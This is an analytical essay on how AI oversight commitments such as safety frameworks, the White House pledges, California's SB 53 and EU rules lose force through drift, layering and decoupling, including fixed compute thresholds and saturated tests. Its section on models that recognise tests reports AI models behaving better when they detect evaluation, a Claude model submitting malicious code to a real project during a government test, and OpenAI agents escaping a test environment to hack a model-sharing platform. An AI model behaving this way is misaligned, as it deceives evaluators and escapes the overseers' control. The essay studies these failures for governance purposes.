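# How AI Oversight Commitments Hollow Out Without Being Repealed

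## What an oversight commitment is and how it can change without repeal

An oversight commitment is a public promise, made in a law, an agreement or a company policy, to check an AI system and act on the findings. Governments and AI developers have made many of these commitments since 2023. Some end when whoever made the promise openly withdraws it. Others hollow out, which means they stay formally in force but lose their power to change what anyone does. Most of the vocabulary for this process comes from political scientists and sociologists, who observed it in pensions, labour law and public agencies long before anyone made promises about AI.

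One example of such a failure is the promise sixteen companies made to the White House in 2023 and 2024 to protect their unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that make up a model and that a thief could copy. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) searched the companies' own publications up to the end of 2024 for three things: cybersecurity practices around the weights, a programme to detect insider threats, and limits on which staff can reach the weights. For eleven of the sixteen, they found no adequate evidence of any of the three. This finding is about disclosure, and companies have decent reasons to keep quiet about security. Some of the eleven hardly develop models at all, and others may guard their weights well. Nobody has withdrawn the promise, but the White House created no mechanism to monitor it and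 attached no penalty, so a company with careless security is in the same position under it as one with excellent security.

### The six parts of a commitment

One part of a commitment can fail while the rest looks sound, so it helps to examine the parts separately. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its published policy on severe risks from its models, is a useful example. The evaluation organisation METR quotes the main provisions in *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025). Broadly, OpenAI commits not to deploy a model that reaches a "High" level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently minimised the associated risks.

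The trigger is the condition that must be met before the duty applies. If it is never met, the rest of the document has no effect. For biological and chemical weapons, OpenAI's trigger is a model that can give a novice meaningfully more help in creating a known threat than the tools available in 2021.

Exceptions suspend the duty even when its trigger has been met. The exception specific to AI is the competitor clause, which lets a developer relax a safeguard because a rival has released a comparable system without that safeguard.

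A commitment also contains key terms that someone has to interpret before applying the rule to a given case. OpenAI's policy depends heavily on "meaningful", "novice" and "sufficiently minimize", and two honest people could read each of them differently.

An oversight commitment needs an overseer, the person or body that decides whether the trigger has been met and whether the response is good enough. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews and approves the threat models that the thresholds are based on. Elsewhere, the overseer may be a board, a regulator or a government laboratory.

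The text is the wording in force on a given date. A company that writes its own policy can usually rewrite it, and OpenAI's is already in its second version. The review procedure is the sequence of tests, reports and sign-offs that is supposed to connect a finding to a decision. A review can run on schedule and produce a long report that no decision-maker uses.

Louis Yiven Zhu of the Oxford Internet Institute divides commitments differently. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, treats a change to a developer's policy as material if it alters the scope, the threshold or trigger, the actor, the strength of the obligation, what the developer must disclose, or the consequence. The two lists overlap, most clearly at the trigger. But Zhu's purpose is to compare successive versions of a document, so all six dimensions are properties of wording. An overseer can lose half its staff, or start interpreting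 "meaningful" more generously, while the text stays the same. Comparing versions would miss these changes, so the overseer and the key terms need to be listed separately.

### The commitments

A safety framework is an AI developer's published policy on how it will test for severe risks and what it will do about them. METR introduced the idea in 2023, and the first example appeared that September. A framework usually starts from a threat model, a plausible route from what a model can do to a catastrophe. It then sets a capability threshold, a level of dangerous ability at which the developer commits to stronger safeguards. By December 2025 twelve developers had published one, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and xAI. In METR's comparison, all twelve describe some form of accountability and some way of updating the policy, but only nine set capability thresholds,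 nine give conditions for holding back a release, and eight give conditions for halting development. Developers also keep revising their frameworks. Zhu counts nine versions of Anthropic's, the Responsible Scaling Policy, and five of xAI's. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) cites version 3.4 of Anthropic's, from July 2026, and a Meta framework that by October 2026 had a new title, the Meta Superintelligence Scaling Framework.

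The White House commitments of 2023 are older than nearly all of these. Seven companies signed in July 2023, eight more in September, and Apple in July 2024. The eight promises cover product safety (internal and external adversarial testing, sharing information about risks), security (protecting weights, rewarding outsiders who report flaws) and public trust (marking AI-generated content, public reporting, research on social risks, work on society's large problems). The companies said they intended to keep them until regulation on the same issues came into force. The July text covered only models more powerful overall than the industry's current frontier, with GPT-4 and Claude 2 as examples. In September the White House changed this to models more powerful than the signing company's own best, which brought in new models from companies that trailed the leaders. Wang and colleagues scored the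 companies on thirty yes-or-no indicators drawn from the text and found an average of 53%, with OpenAI highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%.

At the AI summit in Seoul in May 2024, sixteen companies agreed to publish safety frameworks, and four more joined later. Their promise turned a practice of a few laboratories into something like an industry norm, though with twenty signatories and only twelve published frameworks by the end of 2025, the norm had gaps. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (2026) points out that the signatories selected themselves and can revise their policies alone. When Anthropic changed its Responsible Scaling Policy in May 2025, in ways that some outside observers regarded as weakening it, no external body had standing to object or to demand reasons.

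California has since made part of this a legal requirement through Senate Bill 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which became law on 29 September 2025. A large developer of frontier models must write, publish, implement and comply with a framework that describes how it sets and assesses thresholds for catastrophic risk. If the developer makes a material modification, it has thirty days to publish the new text with a justification, but the act does not define "material modification". The legislature left the thresholds to the developer, which also largely decides the rest of the framework's substance and can later change it.

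The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice works on a similar principle under the EU's AI Act. Signing is voluntary, but signatories must maintain a safety and security framework and give each update to the AI Office, the European Commission's supervisory body for such models. The Code sets more detailed requirements for the trigger than California does. Signatories must define measurable risk tiers in terms of what a model can do, and at least one tier must be a level the model has not yet reached.

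The last item is government AI safety institutes, which are more overseers than promises. Britain and the United States set up the first ones after the Bletchley Park summit of November 2023, and other countries followed. Their technical staff test advanced models, often before release and with the developer's cooperation, and publish research on testing methods. Their founders designed the institutes as laboratories and advisers without licensing power, so an institute's findings change a release only if the developer or another arm of government chooses to act on them.

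### From welfare policy to a theory of gradual change

The theory began in a debate, unrelated to AI, about whether the American welfare state had survived the 1980s and 1990s. The leading view, associated with the political scientist Paul Pierson, was that it largely had. Conservative governments had tried to cut social programmes and mostly failed, because the programmes were popular and had created constituencies ready to defend them. Hacker (2004), in *Privatizing Risk without Privatizing the Welfare State*, accepted that most of the formal rules had survived but argued that the rules were the wrong thing to look at, because work and family life had changed, new risks had appeared, and the same programmes now covered a shrinking share of what could ruin a household.

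His clearest example is a clause that hardly anyone noticed in the Employee Retirement Income Security Act, a law on employee benefits that Congress passed in 1974. The clause exempted from state regulation any health plan that an employer financed directly. At the time, most workplace plans ran through independent insurers, which the states regulated and which pooled risk across many firms. Corporations rushed to finance their own plans, and state insurance law, though never repealed, no longer applied to them. After that, corporations only had to stop Congress from revising the clause, which was easy enough given their lobbying strength and the dullness of the subject.

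Hacker called this drift, meaning that a policy's effect changes while its structure does not. He insisted that drift is often political, because somebody sees the effect changing and blocks the repair. He compared it with two other forms of hidden change, taking conversion from Kathleen Thelen and layering from Eric Schickler. He argued that the form of change depends on how easily people who want to change a policy can do so within the existing rules, and on how hard those rules are to replace. If the rules bend easily but are hard to replace, Hacker expected conversion, in which people work within the rules to change what the policy does. If they are rigid but the political system allows new legislation, he expected layering, in which people build new policy around the old. If the rules are both rigid and hard to replace, the likely result is drift, and if they are neither, it is open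 revision.

In *Beyond Continuity*, Streeck and Thelen (2005) turned these observations about social policy into a general list of the ways institutions change gradually. In the opening chapter, they criticised scholars' tendency to recognise change only when a crisis swept an institution away, and to treat everything else as minor adjustment that helped the existing system carry on. A series of small adjustments can leave an institution doing something quite different, and an observer who dismisses each one as minor will report stability throughout.

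In *Explaining Institutional Change*, Mahoney and Thelen (2010) identify four modes of change and try to explain when each occurs. The modes differ in what happens to the old rules and whether anyone adds new ones.

| Mode | What happens to the old rule | Are there new rules? | Mahoney and Thelen's example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Displacement | Someone removes it, at once or by degrees | Yes, in its place | Market institutions overtaking state-run ones in China and Cuba |
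| Layering | It stays, but works differently because of what surrounds it | Yes, on top of it or beside it | A voucher option added to a system of neighbourhood schools |
| Drift | It stays, nobody updates it, and its effect changes with its surroundings | No | Japanese electoral districts that politicians left alone as voters moved to the cities |
| Conversion | It stays, and people deliberately put it to a different use | No | The YMCA's turn from a religious mission to general community work |

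Drift and conversion are the pair most easily confused, because both leave a rule's wording unchanged. Drift happens when circumstances change and the rule is not updated, whereas conversion happens when people reinterpret the rule. Hacker, Pierson and Thelen (2015), in *Drift and conversion*, give an American example of each. The federal minimum wage is a case of drift, because Congress did not index it to inflation and its value falls every year in which Congress does nothing. The Sherman Antitrust Act of 1890 is a case of conversion, because it was aimed at business trusts "in restraint of trade" until corporations persuaded federal courts that union organising restrained trade too. Galvin and Hacker (2020), in *The Political Effects of Policy Drift*, concede that real cases can mix the two, and they reserve the word drift for changes in effect that involve neither new rules nor a new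 reading of the old ones. They also allow for unintended drift, since legislators may simply lack the votes to update a rule or have other things to do.

The four modes do not always weaken a commitment. In two of the cases that Galvin and Hacker study, welfare and disability insurance, drift made a programme larger. Mahoney and Thelen cite the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, which Congress made weak more or less on purpose in 1964. Officials and civil rights groups then took cases to court and won expansive readings of the statute, which led to one of the strongest affirmative action regimes anywhere. In that case, the gap between rule and enforcement served the rule's purpose. To conclude that a drifted or converted commitment has hollowed out, one has to show separately that it now constrains less than it did.

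### Where change gets in

Mahoney and Thelen's central claim is that gradual change starts in the gap between a rule and its interpretation or enforcement. They treat compliance as something that varies and that people fight over, because rules distribute resources and those who lose by a rule have reason to look for leeway in it. Many theories of institutions allow no such gap. They treat an institution as a habit that people follow without thinking, or as an arrangement in which compliance is everyone's best move, so in these theories only an outside shock can change it.

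They give several reasons why there is always some room. No drafter can make a rule precise enough for every situation. Drafters also have limited foresight, so a provision written against one danger ends up governing another. Rules depend on unwritten shared understandings, and when those fade, a person can follow the letter of a rule while defeating its purpose. And the people who apply a rule are often not the people who made it. An unemployment benefit may go only to those "actively seeking work", for example, and an official has to decide what that means in each case. The same workplace safety statute in the United States has produced very different results under different presidents, depending on how vigorously the inspectorate enforced it.

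OpenAI's promise to "sufficiently minimize" a risk is open to interpretation in the same way. An added difficulty is that a developer applying its own framework may write the rules, judge whether it has met them, and lose money if it finds that it hasn't. The official who judges whether a claimant is seeking work does not write the benefit rules or lose money when a claim fails.

Mahoney and Thelen derive a prediction from the gap. It depends on whether defenders of the existing rule have strong means of blocking change, and whether the rule leaves much discretion to those who interpret or enforce it.

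| | Little discretion in interpreting or enforcing the rule | Much discretion |
|---|---|---|
| **Defenders can block change (strong veto)** | Layering | Drift |
| **Defenders cannot block change (weak veto)** | Displacement | Conversion |

Strong defenders can stop an opponent from abolishing the rule and usually from openly putting it to a new use, but they have more trouble preventing additions. European social democrats, for instance, protected public pensions against dismantling but could not keep conservatives from adding voluntary private schemes alongside them. A veto also does little against drift, because it can only block action, and keeping an old rule effective in a changed world requires action. An opponent's options also depend on how much discretion the rule leaves. Drift and conversion both exploit the gap between the rule and what people do under it, so they require some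 discretion. Where the rule leaves none, an opponent has to add something or replace the whole rule.

Mahoney and Thelen's grid adapts Hacker's but places drift differently. Hacker places it where discretion is low, because a rigid rule that nobody can bend or replace becomes outdated as the world changes. Mahoney and Thelen place it where discretion is high, because they count neglected enforcement as a form of drift, and an agency can only neglect a duty that leaves it some latitude. An AI threshold fixed at a particular score on a particular test leaves almost no discretion. On Hacker's account, it is a prime candidate for drift as models improve, whereas on Mahoney and Thelen's grid we would expect layering. Hacker's placement seems to fit numerical thresholds better, while theirs seems to fit duties that depend on an inspector's effort. The term "drift" probably covers two processes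 with different causes.

A developer that drafts, interprets and amends its own framework faces few formal vetoes, so the grid points towards displacement or conversion. Embarrassment, rival firms and laws like California's may still act as partial vetoes, and actual cases may not fit the grid. Mahoney and Thelen describe people who follow an institution's rules while hoping the institution will disappear, but they also allow that change can be a by-product of a struggle in which no party wanted it.

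### Rules that never governed the work

Drift, layering and conversion all describe a rule whose effect changes over time. A commitment can also be empty from the start through decoupling, in which an organisation displays a formal structure that does not govern its actual work. Zhu traces the idea to a 1977 account by the sociologists John Meyer and Brian Rowan.

The mechanism can operate without fraud, and everyone involved may be sincere. Many organisations survive by adopting the departments, plans and procedures that the public, funders and regulators think a proper organisation should have. But these procedures are general, so they often conflict with the particulars of daily work. Close inspection would put the mismatch on record, so managers inspect lightly, leave goals vague, and rely on staff to work things out informally. Outsiders tend to go along, since assuming good faith is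 easier than checking. The formal structure keeps the organisation respectable but has little to do with how staff keep it running.

Bromley and Powell (2012), in *From Smoke and Mirrors to Walking the Talk*, argue that this familiar gap between policy and practice obscures a more common and more consequential gap between means and ends, in which an organisation carries out its policy faithfully but gets no nearer to the policy's goal. A developer has the first problem if it promises to test each model for dangerous capabilities and then skips the tests, and the second if it runs every test it promised but the tests cannot detect the danger.

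The two problems need different remedies, and fixing one can make the other worse. Auditors who check whether a developer ran its tests will catch one that skipped them but pass one whose tests are useless. Bromley and Powell expect means-ends gaps where it is hard to tell whether an activity produces its intended result. They say these gaps make internal structures more complex, keep reform going indefinitely, and divert resources from the core goal. AI safety testing fits this description well because the catastrophes it is meant to prevent have not happened, so nobody can count how many a given procedure has prevented.

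### The boundary with open repeal

The clearest contrast with all of this is Executive Order 14110, President Biden's October 2023 order on safe, secure and trustworthy AI. Among other things, it required companies building the most powerful models to share safety information with the federal government. President Trump revoked the order, ending the reporting duty, through Executive Order 14148 on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. (Some accounts, including *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity*, attribute the revocation to Executive Order 14179, which came three days later and told agencies to revisit what they had done under the revoked order.) *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) correctly cites the episode as an example of political turnover ending oversight. It is also displacement in its plainest form, because a identifiable person signed the decision on a known date and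 anyone who disliked it knew what to oppose.

Wang and colleagues note that nobody undid the 2023 White House commitments when the same administration revoked the order. The commitments had no monitor and no penalty, so a president who wanted lighter regulation had little to gain by cancelling them.

Whether a change counts as repeal or hollowing out also depends on whether one looks at a single commitment or the whole policy. Version 3 of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy removed the company's commitments to pause unilaterally, meaning whether or not its rivals paused too. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), Anthropic published extensive reasoning for the change, more than some other developers had done when they loosened their own commitments. The pause commitment was openly repealed, but the policy remains in force under the same name without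 one of its strongest provisions, so a reader who checks only whether the policy still exists would miss the change.

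## Drift: fixed thresholds and tests that AI models outgrow

The US federal minimum wage, which Congress never indexed to inflation, has been $7.25 an hour since July 2009. The Bureau of Labor Statistics' consumer price index rose 50%, from 215.351 in July 2009 to 323.048 in July 2025. In July 2025, $7.25 therefore bought what $4.83 had bought in July 2009, a third less. Congress would have had to raise the rate to about $10.88 to keep its value constant.

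The rule also affects fewer people than it did. The Bureau counted 6% of hourly workers at or below the federal minimum in 2010, and 1.1% in 2023. Part of that fall is good news, because market wages rose and many states set higher minimums. But a $7.25 floor has no effect on an employer who would pay $12 anyway. The statute is intact, inspectors can still enforce it, and anyone can look up the minimum and work out how much value it has lost.

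### Compute thresholds

Legislators who want to regulate only the most powerful AI models need a way to identify them, preferably before they are built. Most have chosen training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. A developer can estimate it in advance, and models trained with more of it have generally been more capable. California's SB 53 defines a frontier model as one trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, a threshold that first appeared in President Biden's Executive Order 14110, which has since been revoked. The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations has "high-impact capabilities", which brings extra duties to assess and reduce risk.

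A threshold set at a fixed number of operations becomes less useful over time, because better model designs, cleaner data and more efficient training methods reduce the operations needed for a given level of performance. If that performance takes T operations now and efficiency improves by a factor of g each year, it will take T/gᵗ operations after t years. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimates that g is about six. On that estimate, a result that took 10²⁶ operations when Governor Newsom signed SB 53 in September 2025 took about 1.7 × 10²⁵ a year later. The estimate is uncertain, so the table also shows a pace half as fast.

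| Years after the law fixes the line | Operations needed if g = 3 | Operations needed if g = 6 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 10²⁶ |
| 1 | 3.3 × 10²⁵ | 1.7 × 10²⁵ |
| 2 | 1.1 × 10²⁵ | 2.8 × 10²⁴ |
| 3 | 3.7 × 10²⁴ | 4.6 × 10²³ |

At a rate of sixfold a year, the threshold loses a third of its value in about twelve weeks, while the minimum wage took sixteen years to lose as much. The EU's threshold is a tenth of California's, but at the same rate that difference amounts to only about fifteen months.

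The formula treats g as the same for everyone, which it probably isn't. Many improvements make a big difference only in large training runs. In an example with invented numbers, *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?* (Davidson, 2026) describes a new design that might make training 1.1 times as efficient at 10²⁰ operations and four times as efficient at 10²⁵. If many improvements work like this, repeated division by six exaggerates how easily a small developer can match an older large model, especially towards the bottom of the table. The figures for the first year or two are more reliable because they stay near the scale at which leading companies work.

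Progress could also speed up. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes a report suggesting that AI has dramatically accelerated Anthropic's own AI development. If so, g estimated from past years will be too low for future years.

How much the decay matters depends on what the threshold is for. Some defenders want it to cover whichever models are strongest at the time. They no longer have much interest in a model that matches last year's best with a sixth of the compute, and a fixed threshold works for them as long as the leading companies keep spending more on each training run. Others worry about particular abilities, such as helping a novice make a pathogen. Such an ability is just as dangerous in a cheap model as in an expensive one, and more people can afford to build the cheap one. SB 53 gives some support to both views, because it regulates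 "frontier" models but defines catastrophic risk by absolute amounts of harm, such as more than fifty deaths or serious injuries from a single incident.

### Frontier models below the line

Figures that Anthropic released on 4 December 2026 suggest that the fixed threshold serves even the more modest purpose poorly. Most of the Claude models released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) attributes most of the recent growth in capabilities to algorithmic progress and adds that public estimates of the models' compute have typically been too high. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, had access to the actual numbers.

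The disclosure bears on SB 53 only if Anthropic and the statute count the same operations. Developers first pretrain a model on a huge body of text, then fine-tune it on selected examples and apply reinforcement learning, in which the model practises tasks and receives a score. A figure for pretraining alone could fall below the threshold when the legal total was above it, because SB 53 counts the original training run plus any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or other material modification. *backslashN's Shortform* (backslashN, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that Anthropic's Sam McCandlish clarified on Twitter that the company's figure also includes post-training and reinforcement learning. This is a second-hand report of a short remark, but the two counts seem to agree on including training after pretraining.

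They could still differ in borderline cases. For instance, a developer may use one model to write training text for another, and SB 53 has no express rule on whether the computation used to write that text counts. The recitals of the EU's AI Act do include computation used to generate synthetic data.

So most of the Claude models released in 2026 probably fall outside California's definition of a frontier model, though outsiders can only guess which ones. Vladimir Nesov, who replied to the LessWrong post, thinks several versions of Claude Opus are below the threshold and the larger Mythos and Fable models may well be above it. Nesov had earlier put the Opus 4 series at about 3 × 10²⁶, which would have brought it under the law, but after the disclosure worked from a figure about a quarter as large, which is too low for the law to apply. An outsider could easily have believed for a year that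 a duty applied to a model when it didn't.

Anthropic itself is probably still subject to the law. A company becomes a frontier developer under SB 53 once it trains, or starts to train, one model above the 10²⁶ threshold, and a large frontier developer if its revenue also exceeded $500 million in the previous year. A large frontier developer must have a safety framework and follow it. But the duties to publish a transparency report with each new release and to report critical safety incidents concern frontier models, so they would not apply to a Claude model below the threshold. Anthropic publishes long test reports, known as system cards, for its models anyway, so the public may have lost little so far, but for models below the threshold this disclosure is now voluntary.

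Some of this may not be drift. SB 53 only took effect in January 2026. If legislators relied on the inflated public estimates, they may have set the threshold too high from the start, and the law never covered some of the models they had in mind. If Anthropic's models used to exceed the threshold and then became more efficient, the law stopped covering them, which is drift in the strict sense. Both have probably happened. Telling them apart would require dated compute figures for each model, which AI companies generally keep secret for competitive reasons.

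On the same day, Anthropic co-founder McCandlish said that a threshold of 10²⁶ FLOPs can miss strong models, and that regulators should also look at what a model can do and how fast AI is speeding up research, according to the Chinese technology news site IT之家 (*Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs*, 2026). Anthropic called 10²⁶ a starting point when it supported SB 53, and since June 2026 it has recommended 10²⁵ for models from large developers. McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most rivals because the company believes it trains more efficiently than they do, though it cannot see their figures.

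By the arithmetic above, a tenfold cut to the threshold in January 2027 would return it to roughly the capability level it marked when Newsom signed the bill. Legislators would need to make another tenfold cut fifteen months later to restore it again.

McCandlish also blamed the compute line for SB 53's failure to cover the Hugging Face incident of July 2026, in which OpenAI agents escaped a test environment and broke into a platform for sharing AI models, but the evidence for that is weaker. Pho (2026) reports in *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* that the state's position was that the hack did not meet the law's reporting threshold. That could refer to the model's size, but the statute's definition of a critical safety incident is a simpler explanation, because it counts losing control of a frontier model only if this causes death or bodily injury.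 Newsom's response also supports this explanation. *Executive Order N-9-26* (State of California, 2026) asked for advice on widening the definition to cover loss of control, and did not list the compute line among the amendments to consider. If the definition is the reason, the incident is not an example of drift, because the rule was already this narrow when it passed in 2025.

Hacker's account of drift suggests looking for someone who benefits from an outdated rule and blocks its repair. The leading companies' public positions in 2026 do not fit that account well. Anthropic wants a lower threshold, and *OpenAI asks for more regulation from California after its own cybersecurity incidents* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) reports that OpenAI asked the state to strengthen the law after the hack. But public requests are easy to make and don't show what a company's lobbyists will accept when a bill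 reaches committee.

Nesov argues that the damage is smaller than it looks, because what matters is how much compute the most dangerous abilities require. If Anthropic's Fable 5 took 3 × 10²⁶ operations, and newer methods are three times as efficient, then a model of the same strength still takes 10²⁶ and a better one takes more. A threshold of 10²⁶ would then still cover the models that matter most. These inputs are guesses, and even if they are right, the argument would soon fail, since another threefold gain in efficiency would put a Fable 5 equivalent well below the threshold.

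A different measure may help, but it drifts in its own way. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that AI companies adopt common limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how badly a model predicts text. Efficiency gains don't erode such a limit as they do a compute threshold, because a more efficient method achieves a lower loss with the same compute and so reaches the limit sooner. But Kaplan objects that loss leaves out reinforcement learning, the stage of training that teaches models to write code and solve scientific problems. As developers get more from that stage, models with the same loss can differ more in what they can do. A limit on loss would also give companies a reason to put more of their effort into reinforcement learning.

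### Tests that stop giving an answer

Most safety frameworks rely on capability tests, which should stay useful longer than a compute threshold because they measure the model itself. But these tests also go out of date when models score so close to the maximum that the tests can no longer measure further improvement.

CORE-Bench, for example, tests whether a model can reproduce a published paper's results from its code and data. According to an English text posted with a translation on the Chinese site 53AI, the success rate was roughly 20% in 2024, and models had saturated the test fifteen months later. Once several models score close to the maximum, the test cannot distinguish a model that has barely mastered the task from one that could do something far harder.

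METR has met the same problem with a measure designed to last. It estimates a model's time horizon, which is the length of task the model can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a skilled person. The measure has no maximum score in principle, but in practice it is limited by the longest tasks in the collection. METR found that Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic announced in April 2026, had a time horizon of at least sixteen hours, near the upper limit of what the existing tasks could measure. Longer tasks are expensive to add because somebody has to design them and pay experts to attempt them, and a sixteen-hour task takes an expert two working days. By November, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) reported in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the capabilities most relevant to AI research were getting harder to measure.

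A saturated test should not by itself let a dangerous model through. Developers mostly use these tests to show that a model cannot do something dangerous. If a model passes them all, the danger has not been ruled out, so a cautious developer would apply the stronger safeguards. Anthropic did this as a precaution in May 2025, when it could no longer rule out that Claude Opus 4 had reached the company's threshold for biological and chemical weapons.

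The commitment weakens when the developer instead replaces the test with softer evidence. Anthropic's February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6 acknowledges that the model had saturated most of the automated tests for autonomous AI research, so they no longer helped show that it was below the next threshold. Anthropic based its conclusion mainly on a survey of its own staff, who did not think the model could soon replace a junior researcher.

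The staff may well have been right. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Claude Opus 4.6*, a commentary on the system card, agrees that Anthropic chose the correct safety level but argues that its process is breaking down and will not reliably give the right answer for later models. An outsider can rerun an automated test. Nobody outside can rerun a survey of employees, whose employer wants to release the model. The capability threshold in the policy could stay exactly the same while the evidence for being below it changed from a score to an opinion. (Developers sometimes rewrite the thresholds as well, which is a different process.)

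No single employer causes the inflation that erodes a minimum wage, but an AI developer makes the models that outgrow its own tests. The developer also usually decides how much to spend on replacement tests, and it has some warning that they will be needed, since it knows what it is about to train.

### Models that recognise a test

A test can also fail while its scores still look informative. Many safety tests put a model in an invented situation, such as an office where it could read private emails or sabotage a colleague's code, and record what it does. The result is useful only if the model would behave the same way in a real situation. A model that can distinguish tests from real use may behave well because it has detected the test.

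The *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by a large group of experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, concluded that it had become more common for models to distinguish tests from real use, which made reliable testing before release harder. The Opus 4.6 system card describes an extreme case. Anthropic had arranged an outside evaluation, as a careful developer should, and Apollo Research tested an early version of the model. The model remarked so often that it seemed to be in a test that Apollo gave no formal assessment. Apollo did not think its results would reveal much about the model's alignment without substantial further work.

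A model may mention a test without behaving differently because of it. Researchers can check by changing the model's internal activity. In 2025 Anthropic found patterns of activity in Claude Sonnet 4.5 that corresponded to the idea of being tested, suppressed them, and saw misbehaviour increase in some scenarios. The effect was moderate, and suppressing a pattern can disturb other things in the model, but the result suggests that some of the good behaviour depended on recognising the test.

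Results from the UK AI Security Institute, a government testing laboratory, are hard to interpret for the same reason. During one of its cybersecurity tests in July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 submitted malicious code to a real software project. The institute later replayed the scenario with several models and described the results in *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (2026). Newer Claude models attacked less often and said more often that they were being tested. The attack rate alone doesn't show whether Anthropic had trained the newer models to behave better, they had become better at spotting a replay, or both.

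A saturated test is easy to spot because the scores bunch at the top, but a test that models recognise tends to produce reassuring results. As models get better at recognising tests, a rule that requires a developer to run a behavioural test and act on a bad result will therefore trigger less often, even if the developer runs every test faithfully. This would look the same as a real improvement in the models' behaviour. Researchers get some warning when models say they suspect a test, but they would lose it if models stopped voicing the suspicion.

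### Ways to keep a rule up to date

The usual remedy for drift in the minimum wage is indexing. Washington State's voters tied their minimum wage to consumer prices in 1998, and other states have since done the same. The wage then rises automatically unless people who prefer a lower one win a vote to stop it.

The equivalent for a compute threshold would be to divide it by g every year. Neither California nor the EU does this, and there are good reasons to hesitate. A government statistical agency publishes the price index every month using an established method, but training efficiency has no official index, and companies keep much of the data secret. Errors would also compound. If the law assumed that g was six when it was really three, the threshold would be eight times too low after three years. Even with the right value of g, the threshold would soon be low enough to cover models that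 start-ups can afford to train, although SB 53's revenue test would spare those firms the heaviest duties.

Relative definitions avoid the need for an index. The White House's September 2023 standard, the signing company's own best model, rises whenever that company builds a better one. The EU Code requires one risk tier that the model has not yet reached, so developers must add a new tier when a model outgrows the old ones. The weakness of a relative standard is that it depends on the developer's own position. A company that trails the leaders can surpass its own best model without coming near a dangerous ability, and a leader's small upgrade may escape the standard if the company judges it no more powerful than the last model.

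Most laws use some form of review instead. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which Newsom commissioned from a group of academics, advised legislators to provide ways to adjust thresholds over time and to replace the measure itself. California's own legislation moved away from this approach. Senator Scott Wiener's SB 1047, which Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have let a state agency reset the compute threshold by regulation from 2027. In his veto message, Newsom objected, among other things, that a law focused on the largest models could give the public a false sense of security, since smaller ones might prove just as dangerous.

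SB 53, the narrower bill that followed, uses the same 10²⁶ threshold. A July 2025 version authorised the attorney general to update the definition of a large developer through rulemaking. The final act only requires the state's Department of Technology to recommend changes to the definitions each year, starting by 1 January 2027. Only the legislature can change the threshold, even if the department reports that it is out of date. Hacker's theory predicts drift in this situation, where the rule is rigid and changing it requires a new political majority.

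The state has begun to revise the law by other means. In November 2026 it published the recommendations that Newsom's order had requested. The Governor of California's *Governor Newsom's nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026) describes baseline standards for all AI companies, independent testing throughout a model's development, and authority to order an emergency shutdown. If the legislature passed standards that covered every company, the compute threshold would matter much less. The existing threshold remains in force while the legislature considers these proposals.

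*Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report with Scott Singer as lead writer, notes that SB 53 has inspired similar frameworks in New York and Illinois, and treats the choice of which companies to cover as one that California still has to get right. It also notes that because AI changes so quickly, a government that acts early may entrench a rule that doesn't work, while one that waits may leave people exposed to serious harm. A power to update the rule eases that dilemma a little, since a mistake in the first version does less damage when an agency can correct it.

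The EU gave its regulator the strongest powers of this kind. The AI Act lets the European Commission amend the 10²⁵ threshold without a new law, and names algorithmic improvements and more efficient hardware as reasons to do so. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold, on its own initiative or after an alert from a panel of independent scientists, if the model's capabilities or impact match those of models above it. It can consider benchmark results, model size and number of users. The threshold is only a presumption, so a developer whose model is above it may argue that the model does not belong there.

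A regulator could address the problem shown in Kaplan's figures by designating an efficient model by name, whatever its compute. To do so, it would need staff who can identify such a model and evidence of what the model can do. Much of that evidence would have to come from tests, including the kinds that models saturate or detect as tests. The Commission could enforce the rules for general-purpose models only from August 2026, and it does not appear to have changed the threshold or designated a model below it.

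## Layering: exceptions and parallel rules added to a pledge

### Delegated certification and the 737 MAX

A U.S. airline cannot put a new type of airliner into service until the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) has certified the design. Congress has never repealed that requirement, but it has long allowed the FAA to delegate parts of certification. Rules the agency added over the decades changed who does much of the checking.

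For much of that time, the FAA appointed individual engineers to act on its behalf. The engineers worked for manufacturers but answered to the FAA on certification. In 2005 the FAA created Organization Designation Authorization, under which it authorises a company to run a certification unit and the company picks the members. Boeing's unit started in 2009 and grew to about 1,500 people, who were supposed to represent the FAA while reviewing their employer's designs.

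The FAA certified the 737 MAX in March 2017. Two of the aircraft crashed, one off Indonesia in October 2018 and one in Ethiopia in March 2019, killing 346 people. In both crashes, flight control software called MCAS reacted to a false reading from one sensor and repeatedly pushed the nose down.

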